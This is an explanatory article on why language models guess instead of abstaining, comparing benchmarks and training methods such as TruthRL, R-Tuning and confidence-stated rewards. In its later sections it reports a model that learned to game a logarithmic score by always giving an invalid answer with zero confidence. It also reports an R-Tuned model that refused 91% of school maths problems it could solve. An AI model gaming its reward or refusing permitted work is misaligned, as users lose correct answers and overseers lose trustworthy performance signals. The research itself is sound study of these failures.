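Reasoning modes normally use the same parameters, so they offer a partial check on whether a model has stored the facts it declines to give. With reasoning, Sonnet 4 got 34% of the fifth tier right instead of 15%. Reasoning can't supply facts of this kind, so Sonnet 4 must have stored many of those it had declined to give. It was still 43 points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the facts behind that gap could be missing or stored but not given.

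Other Claude models declined many questions without reasoning that they could answer with it, or the reverse. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy on the fifth tier rose from 25% to 71% when it reasoned first, while its error rate rose only from 1% to 6%. Reasoning lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the same tier from 77% to 48% as refusals increased.

A model that answers more often can also make many more errors. On the three hardest tiers, reasoning raised the share of questions DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) got right from 19% to 49%, and the share it got wrong from 8% to 32%. Among the questions it did not get right, the share it answered wrongly instead of declining rose from 10% to 63%. High reasoning effort led the Jais models to refuse more often, so reasoning does not make every model more willing to answer.

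Avoiding errors doesn't always lower accuracy this much. On the three hardest tiers, GPT-4.1 got 50% right and 49% wrong, while GPT-5 got 47% right and 21% wrong. The two models may not store the same facts, so this comparison doesn't directly measure how much abstaining lowers accuracy. It does show that one model can abstain much more often than another and still get about as many answers right.

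### A second benchmark

AA-Omniscience provides an independent measurement. Jackson and colleagues wrote its 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software. Its net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so declining to answer does not lower the score.

In their results from November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort both got 39% of the questions right. Grok 4's wrong-answer share was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%, so out of every 100 questions, Grok 4 got about 39 wrong and GPT-5 about 49. GPT-5 in reasoning mode also guessed more than Grok 4 on Li's hardest tiers, but the shares there were much lower, about 40% for GPT-5 and 30% for Grok 4.

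Jackson and colleagues also found low hallucination rates in Claude 4.5 Haiku, the smallest model in Anthropic's range, and Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. Both knew less than the leading models. The contrast between the similarly sized Jais and Qwen models also came from this benchmark.

Developers don't disclose the sizes of the leading models in late 2026, but the results still show only a loose link between how much a model knows and how readily it guesses. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as of 1 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) of 46. It therefore got about 22% of the questions wrong, or roughly 70% of those it didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.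 Those figures imply that it got about 59% of all questions right and only 5% wrong.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest wrong-answer share, at 4%. Its net score was at most 46, the score of third-placed Fable 5.1, so it answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly. A user who can check the answers might prefer Fable, but either Gemini model would be better for someone who can't.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2025 because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores.

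In OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, the wrong-answer share fell from 99% for o4-mini to 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. On Li's hardest tiers, it fell from 51% to 5% for the same two models. Both drops are large, but quoting only the 33% would give a very different impression of the newer model than quoting only the 5%.

### Errors on facts the model holds

A wrong answer on an obscure question could be a guess, a falsehood the model learned from its training text or a failure to retrieve a stored fact. Li found evidence that learned falsehoods are uncommon. He compared pairs of models from different developers that had both got at least ten of the same fifth- and sixth-tier questions wrong. The median pair never gave the same wrong answer, and on average the two models' answers matched on only 2% of the questions both got wrong. If the errors came from false statements on the web, models trained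 on much of the same web text should have given the same wrong answers more often. By contrast, variants that shared parameters gave the same wrong answer on 30% to 55% of the questions both got wrong.

Retrieval failures are harder to rule out. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) studied them in ten base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote questions about the 2020 and 2022 editions of 100 recurring events and drew 150 answers to each question from every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the answers as correct, hallucinated or admitting ignorance. The researchers kept only questions that a model had answered correctly several times but had also answered wrongly.

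They argue that the model must hold the facts these questions ask for, and that its wrong answers are therefore failures of retrieval. They also found that correct answers to a question resembled one another more than wrong answers did. A classifier trained on two thirds of the labelled answers sorted the rest with about 87% accuracy, and it worked no better on the larger models.

The study shows that one wrong answer is weak evidence that a small model lacks a fact. Several correct answers also don't prove that the model has fully stored it. A model that knew only that a tournament's winner was one of ten candidates, and picked among them at random, would still be right about 15 times in 150. Labelling errors add some doubt, since Claude's labels matched human judgement on about 88% of a sample of 1,000 answers.

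Ricco and colleagues also conclude that lack of knowledge is not the main cause of hallucinations. Their experiment can't show this, because they excluded the questions that a model never answered correctly. It also can't show whether small models are more likely than large ones to get a question wrong when they can sometimes answer it correctly, because they tested no large models. They drew answers at random from each model's probabilities, so a model that gave the right answer a 60% chance would still have been wrong 40% of the time. Taking the model's most likely answer would have avoided those errors.

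Partial knowledge can also lead to made-up details. Li regularly asks new models about Hackergame, a hacking contest run by students at his old university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real names.

### Why the comparisons can't isolate size

The instructions a model receives affect how often it declines. Li's general instructions are to answer directly and concisely, which may encourage guessing, but in his questions about computer scientists he invites the model to admit ignorance. A model's share on his hard tiers therefore mixes its behaviour under two prompts. The type of fact also matters, as models gave wrong answers to 37% to 47% of questions about founding years but to fewer than 1% of questions about capitals. Capitals are better known, but a year is also easy to guess at,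 because any plausible four-digit number will do.

The grading also adds uncertainty. Li used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and estimates, from a manual check, that it misgrades 0.1% to 0.2% of answers. That estimate doesn't cover mistakes in the answer key. A question with a wrong official answer ends up in the seventh tier because the landmark models all appear to miss it. When Li corrected five such answers, all five questions moved down to the fifth tier, because models had already been answering them correctly. Faulty questions inflate the wrong-answer share most for the strongest models, which miss few other questions.

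Even a perfect test of released models wouldn't show why some guess more often than others. Developers rarely publish the full details of their post-training, and many don't publish model sizes. Models in one family can also differ in more than size, since a developer may train the small version on different data or on the large version's answers. Models with 8 billion parameters vary widely in how often they guess, so size alone doesn't determine the rate. Finding the other causes requires changing a single model's training while keeping its size fixed.

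## Training and grading that teach a model to abstain

Developers can change how readily a model guesses without changing its size. Kalai and colleagues argue that most developers currently encourage guessing when they should discourage it, because the benchmarks they compete on reward it.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A model that has no information about a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average if it names a date, and zero if it declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change this, because a guess still scores better than "I don't know" when the search finds nothing useful.

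Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10, so "I don't know" can earn partial credit, but it may still score below a passable response that contains made-up facts. They conclude that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks keep penalizing models for admitting uncertainty.

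Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *TruthRL* how strongly the reward shapes a model's behaviour. They trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, in which a model answers each question several times and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. One version earned +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other was scored the same way, except that declining to answer earned 0.

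Before this training, the model got 32% of factual questions right and 53% wrong, and declined the other 15%. The right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy to 37% and the error rate to 63%, and the model stopped declining. With the three-way reward, the model got 31% right and about 20% wrong, and declined nearly half. The two versions differ only in the reward, so the results support the claim that a right-or-wrong reward teaches guessing. The comparison doesn't show how far public benchmarks influence the rewards that developers choose.

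### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state how confident the model should be before it answers. Call this target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability q of being right, answering earns on average

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

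This is positive only when q is greater than t, so answering pays only above the target.

For a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should decline. A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty as 2, which would lower the threshold to two thirds, so a model that was only 70% sure would gain by answering.

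Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioural calibration for following this rule at every target. They reverse the condition in the sentence that defines it, where the model says "I don't know" when its probability of being right is *greater* than the target. It should decline when the probability is lower.

India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine deduct points for wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers have also used such penalties in hallucination tests, but mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues argue that a hidden penalty makes the ranking arbitrary, because a model that guesses more ranks higher when the penalty is small, and one that abstains more ranks higher when it is large. If the question states the penalty, a single model can adjust and do best at every level. They want mainstream tests, such as the software-repair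 benchmark SWE-bench, to include stated penalties.

### Whether small models can tell what they don't know

The penalty rule is useful only if a model is more confident about facts it has stored than about facts it hasn't. Early evidence suggested that small models would be at a disadvantage. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with model size in almost all cases. Accuracy also improved with size, but they saw no obvious causal connection between accuracy and calibration.

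In newer work, a model's size matters less to how well it judges its own answers. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, had models of different sizes judge their own answers to general and specialized questions. Smaller models were less accurate, but the reliability of their confidence estimates was largely stable across sizes, and the most capable model was not always the best at judging its own answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports more mixed results. Self-checking improved between Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, but results from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed that models of similar size can differ in reliability. The study covers too few sizes to establish a trend.

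The method used to measure a model's confidence also matters. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) compared seven methods on small models. The probabilities of individual tokens gave no useful signal, but semantic entropy did. To calculate it, a program draws several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. This result fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding, from a similar measure, that small base models are well calibrated. Semantic entropy takes more computation, however, because the model has to answer each question several times. The study used the signal to pass uncertain questions to a larger model, which raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points but used more tokens in all 35 combinations of model and dataset.

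A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is right. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer comes with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured 0.56 for Qwen3-4B on SimpleQA. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger and more accurate model, also scored 0.56, while GPT-5 scored 0.84.

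### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Developers often adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of sample answers. If a model guesses because it lacks facts, including those facts in the samples can make the guessing worse.

Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model hallucinated more as the share of new facts in its fine-tuning data grew, according to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). Kalai and colleagues describe the same work as showing that fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucination at first and increase it later.

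A likely reason is that the model learns a way of answering along with the facts. Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model gets a question it can't answer, it imitates the sample answers to questions that were unfamiliar during fine-tuning. If those samples stated facts confidently, the model answers confidently too. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, which also summarizes this work, cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

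A small model has room for any particular list of facts, but adding the list after pretraining can also make it lose other facts. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models learned about one set of individuals in pretraining and another in fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, their performance on the first set dropped quickly, while they learned about the second slowly. Mixing some of the old material back in only partly prevented the loss. The study also found that models become overconfident about people they haven't learned about as soon as they start acquiring knowledge, and that overcoming this takes many training steps.

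Wei and colleagues saw a similar effect with ordinary fine-tuning. They trained two models on the correct answers to questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, whether or not the models already knew those answers. On four sets of questions, the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 53% to 75%, and its accuracy fell from 32% to 25%. This doesn't cleanly replicate Gekhman and colleagues' result, because none of the training answers was "I don't know", so the model could have learned never to decline from the format alone.

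### Refusals taught by example

If models imitate the sample answers for unfamiliar questions, a developer can replace those answers with "I don't know". R-Tuning does this, and Wei and colleagues compared it with their own method. For R-Tuning, they drew 256 answers from the model for each training question. If none was right, they changed the sample answer to "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model as usual.

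The table shows averages over CRAG and three other question sets, which the models answered without consulting documents. "Three-way reward" is TruthRL, the reinforcement learning method that gives a reward of 0 for declining to answer.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | Correct answers only | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
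| | R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| | Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Correct answers only | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| | R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| | Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

R-Tuning cut errors sharply in the Qwen model, but it also removed more than half of the right answers. It seems to have taught the Llama model almost nothing about which answers to withhold. Withholding 37% of the original Llama model's answers at random would have lowered its error rate to the same 33.5% and left about 20% of questions answered correctly, as R-Tuning did. The Qwen model did better than random withholding, which would have left about 4% right at the same 11.3% error rate, compared with the 9.8% that R-Tuning kept.

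Refusal can also spread to subjects where it is inappropriate. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the original model got 83% right and declined fewer than 1%. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it declined 91% and got 2.4% right. Some of those refusals may have been justified, because the training may have left the model unable to solve the problems. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone had cut maths accuracy to 16%, probably because the short sample answers taught the model to skip the working. Even so, the R-Tuned model had apparently learned to say "I don't know" as a style of answering, and did so on problems the original model could solve.

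### Rewarding a model for declining

A reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer matches the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues with a confidence target of 50%, although the model isn't told the target. Training with this reward worked much better than R-Tuning in both models. Llama's error rate fell by about 33 points and its accuracy by 1. Qwen's error rate fell by about 49 points and its accuracy by 4. If Llama had instead withheld answers at random, reaching the same error rate would have cut its accuracy from 32% to about 12%.

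One reason may be that the samples in R-Tuning are fixed, while reinforcement learning compares each answer with the others the model gives to the same question at that point in training. Declining scores higher than a wrong answer and lower than a right one, so it becomes more likely when the other answers are all wrong and less likely when some are right. Wei and colleagues also tried giving the model a reward of +1 for declining questions it had got wrong 256 times before training. This didn't improve the results, perhaps because the list of questions went out of date as the model learned.

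Training used only CRAG, but the gains carried over to the other three question sets. On those sets, Llama's average error rate fell from 56% to 22%, while its accuracy went from 29% to 28%. Qwen's error rate fell from 66% to 14% and its accuracy from 20% to 17%. On the school maths problems, the model trained with the three-way reward declined to answer only 2.7% of them and got 85% right, slightly more than before.

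The trained models still misjudged some kinds of question. MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, contains questions that require combining several facts. After training, Llama got 8% of these right and 16% wrong. A model following a 50% target should get at least as many right as wrong, so Llama would have scored better by declining them all.

The method is also sensitive to how answers are graded in training. When Wei and colleagues used simple rules instead of a language model to grade the answers, the trained model declined about 96% of the questions and got essentially none right. They attribute this to the rules missing partly correct answers and other nuances. If a grader often marks good answers as wrong, declining becomes the safest policy. The size of the reward for declining matters less. In tests where the model was given retrieved documents to read, raising that reward from −0.5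 to +0.5 reduced errors from 27% to 16% and accuracy from 58% to 50%.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Another approach lets the model answer every question but trains it to say how likely the answer is to be right. A user or a program can then discard answers below any chosen threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

R = c − (s − c)²

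where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, long used for grading weather forecasts. If an answer has probability q of being right, the average reward is highest when s equals q, and it is then q². So the model does best by picking its most likely answer and stating its confidence honestly.

Some other scoring rules don't have this property. When Damani and colleagues replaced the Brier score with a logarithmic one in a guessing game, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence every time, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct.

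Wu and colleagues derived the same reward formula from the penalty rule. They rescaled the rule's reward to keep the penalties bounded, then averaged it over all confidence targets from 0 to 1. Training on this average in effect trains the model for every target at once.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with eight paragraphs of text, but they had often removed the paragraphs containing the answer. On standard questions of this type, which include all the needed text, the model got 62% right, compared with 63% for the same model trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Its calibration error was 3 points, compared with 37 for the other model. They then tested it on factual questions that it had to answer from memory, using TriviaQA, which covers fairly well-known facts, and SimpleQA, which covers obscure ones.

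| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA: accuracy | AUC | Calibration error | SimpleQA: accuracy | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.8% | 0.51 | 37 points | 13.5% | 0.50 | 81 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 62.2% | 0.50 | 38 | 12.4% | 0.50 | 88 |
| Reward with stated confidence | 60.8% | 0.73 | 6 | 12.1% | 0.60 | 34 |

The skill carried over well to familiar facts but less well to obscure ones, where small models need it most. On SimpleQA, the model became much less confident but got only slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. When Damani and colleagues asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The model trained to state its confidence also gave a wrong name, but with 25% confidence, and noted that the person was not well known in the field. Someone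 would still have to act on that low confidence to keep the wrong name out of the answer.

OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B showed similar improvements. In both, calibration error on new subjects fell by more than a third, and accuracy was within 2 points of what the right-or-wrong reward produced.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on maths problems and then tested it on SimpleQA. Its AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 while its accuracy stayed at about 6%, so the training had taught the model something about which facts it knew without adding to them. If the model declined to answer whenever its confidence was below 50%, the share of questions on which it either answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer would rise from 14% to 54%. With an accuracy of 6%, this implies that wrong answers would fall from 80–86% of questions to 40–46%, and declined questions would rise from 8–20% to 48–60%.

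Wu and colleagues describe this as a transferable skill, independent of knowledge, and note that the model's calibration rivals that of much larger models. The improvement is real, but the comparison makes the model's calibration look better than it is. Its calibration error of 46 points matched that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was badly overconfident, while GPT-5's error was 10 points. The small model would still have answered more than 40% of the questions wrongly, although declining every question would have meant giving up right answers to only 6% of them.

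### Following a target given in the question

Wu and colleagues first tried the more direct method, putting a random confidence target in each training question and applying the matching penalty for errors. But the model declined about equally often whatever the target was, and it declined too much even when the instructions allowed any guess. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning from so many targets at once. Mohamadi and colleagues had argued that a model's limited capacity would prevent it from adapting to every error penalty.

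*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler explanation, based on the training algorithm. The algorithm scores each answer by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward for that question, and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are wrong and the other half are "I don't know". At a confidence target of 50%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, so the rewards are −1 and 0, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The scores are then −1 for the wrong answers and +1 for declining. At a target of 90%, the penalty is 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the scores are again −1 and +1. The division removes the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one. The difference remains only if the model's answers to the same question include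 right answers, wrong answers and refusals, which seldom happened.

He and colleagues removed the division. Because large penalties could then destabilize training, they also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, in a way that leaves the best decision unchanged. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems and factual questions. On average over eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions declined from about 19% to 49%. The share of given answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. As shares of all questions, errors fell from roughly 26% to 10%, and right answers from 55% to 41%. A model with 4 billion parameters therefore had enough capacity to adjust its answers to the target. When the researchers restored the division, the model again stopped responding to the target, which is good evidence for their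 explanation.

Most of this success came from reasoning tasks. On competition maths, raising the target removed wrong answers much faster than right ones. Results on factual questions were weaker. The table uses a score that gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for declining, where t is the target, averaged over targets from 0% to 90%. "Forced accuracy" is accuracy when the model has to answer every question.

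| Test and model | Forced accuracy, ordinary reward | Forced accuracy, trained with targets | Score, ordinary reward | Score, trained with targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, 4B | 13.8% | 14.2% | −0.173 | −0.048 |
| AA-Omniscience, 30B | 18.2% | 20.0% | −0.198 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA Verified, 4B | 5.2% | 4.8% | −0.213 | −0.107 |
| SimpleQA Verified, 30B | 9.4% | 8.3% | −0.309 | −0.132 |

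Training with targets improved every score and hardly changed what the models could answer when forced. But every score was still below 0, which a model would get by declining every question. On SimpleQA Verified, only 8% or 9% of the answers that the models still gave were right. Their accuracy fell short of the target by 38 points on average for the 4B model and 37 for the 30B one, almost as much as without this training. He and colleagues point out that errors on such questions mostly reflect missing knowledge, so there are few answerable questions to separate from the rest. That explains why the models got few questions right, but they could still have declined more of the ones they got wrong.

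### What small models pay in accuracy

A small model might have to give up more right answers than a large one to avoid the same number of errors. Wei and colleagues came closest to testing this when they applied the three-way reward to five models of different sizes. Each accuracy figure here is the net score they report plus the error rate.

| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
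|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0% | 48.9% | 45.1% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.1% | 38.1% | 45.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.0% | 50.4% | 38.4% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8% | 56.6% | 43.5% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.2% | 58.2% | 27.1% | 18.2% |

After training, all five models had error rates between 16% and 22%, despite a tenfold range in size. Only Qwen2.5 3B lost accuracy, and it also had the largest drop in errors. The other 3-billion-parameter model gained slightly in accuracy. These results are encouraging for small models but don't answer the question, because the models had retrieved documents to read. Training may have made them better at reading, which would hide the right answers they lost by declining. Wei and colleagues report results on answering from memory only for the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

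He and colleagues tested models of two sizes on facts from memory, and neither lost more than about a point of accuracy when forced to answer. That measure shows whether training damaged a model's knowledge, but not how many right answers the model withholds when it is free to decline. Nobody seems to have compared how much accuracy small and large models lose for the same drop in errors when they answer from memory.

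Abstaining may be no worse a trade for a small model than for a large one, because the small model has more errors to avoid and fewer right answers to lose. Suppose two models each abstain on half of the questions they would get wrong and a fifth of those they would get right. A small model with 10 right and 80 wrong answers out of 100 would lose 2 right answers and avoid 40 errors. A large model with 50 right and 40 wrong would lose 10 right answers and avoid 20 errors. This assumes that both models are equally good at recognizing their own errors. Kapikiran and colleagues found that reliability was largely stable across sizes, but the results on SimpleQA suggest that the signal is weak for obscure facts, which make up a larger share of the facts a small model lacks.
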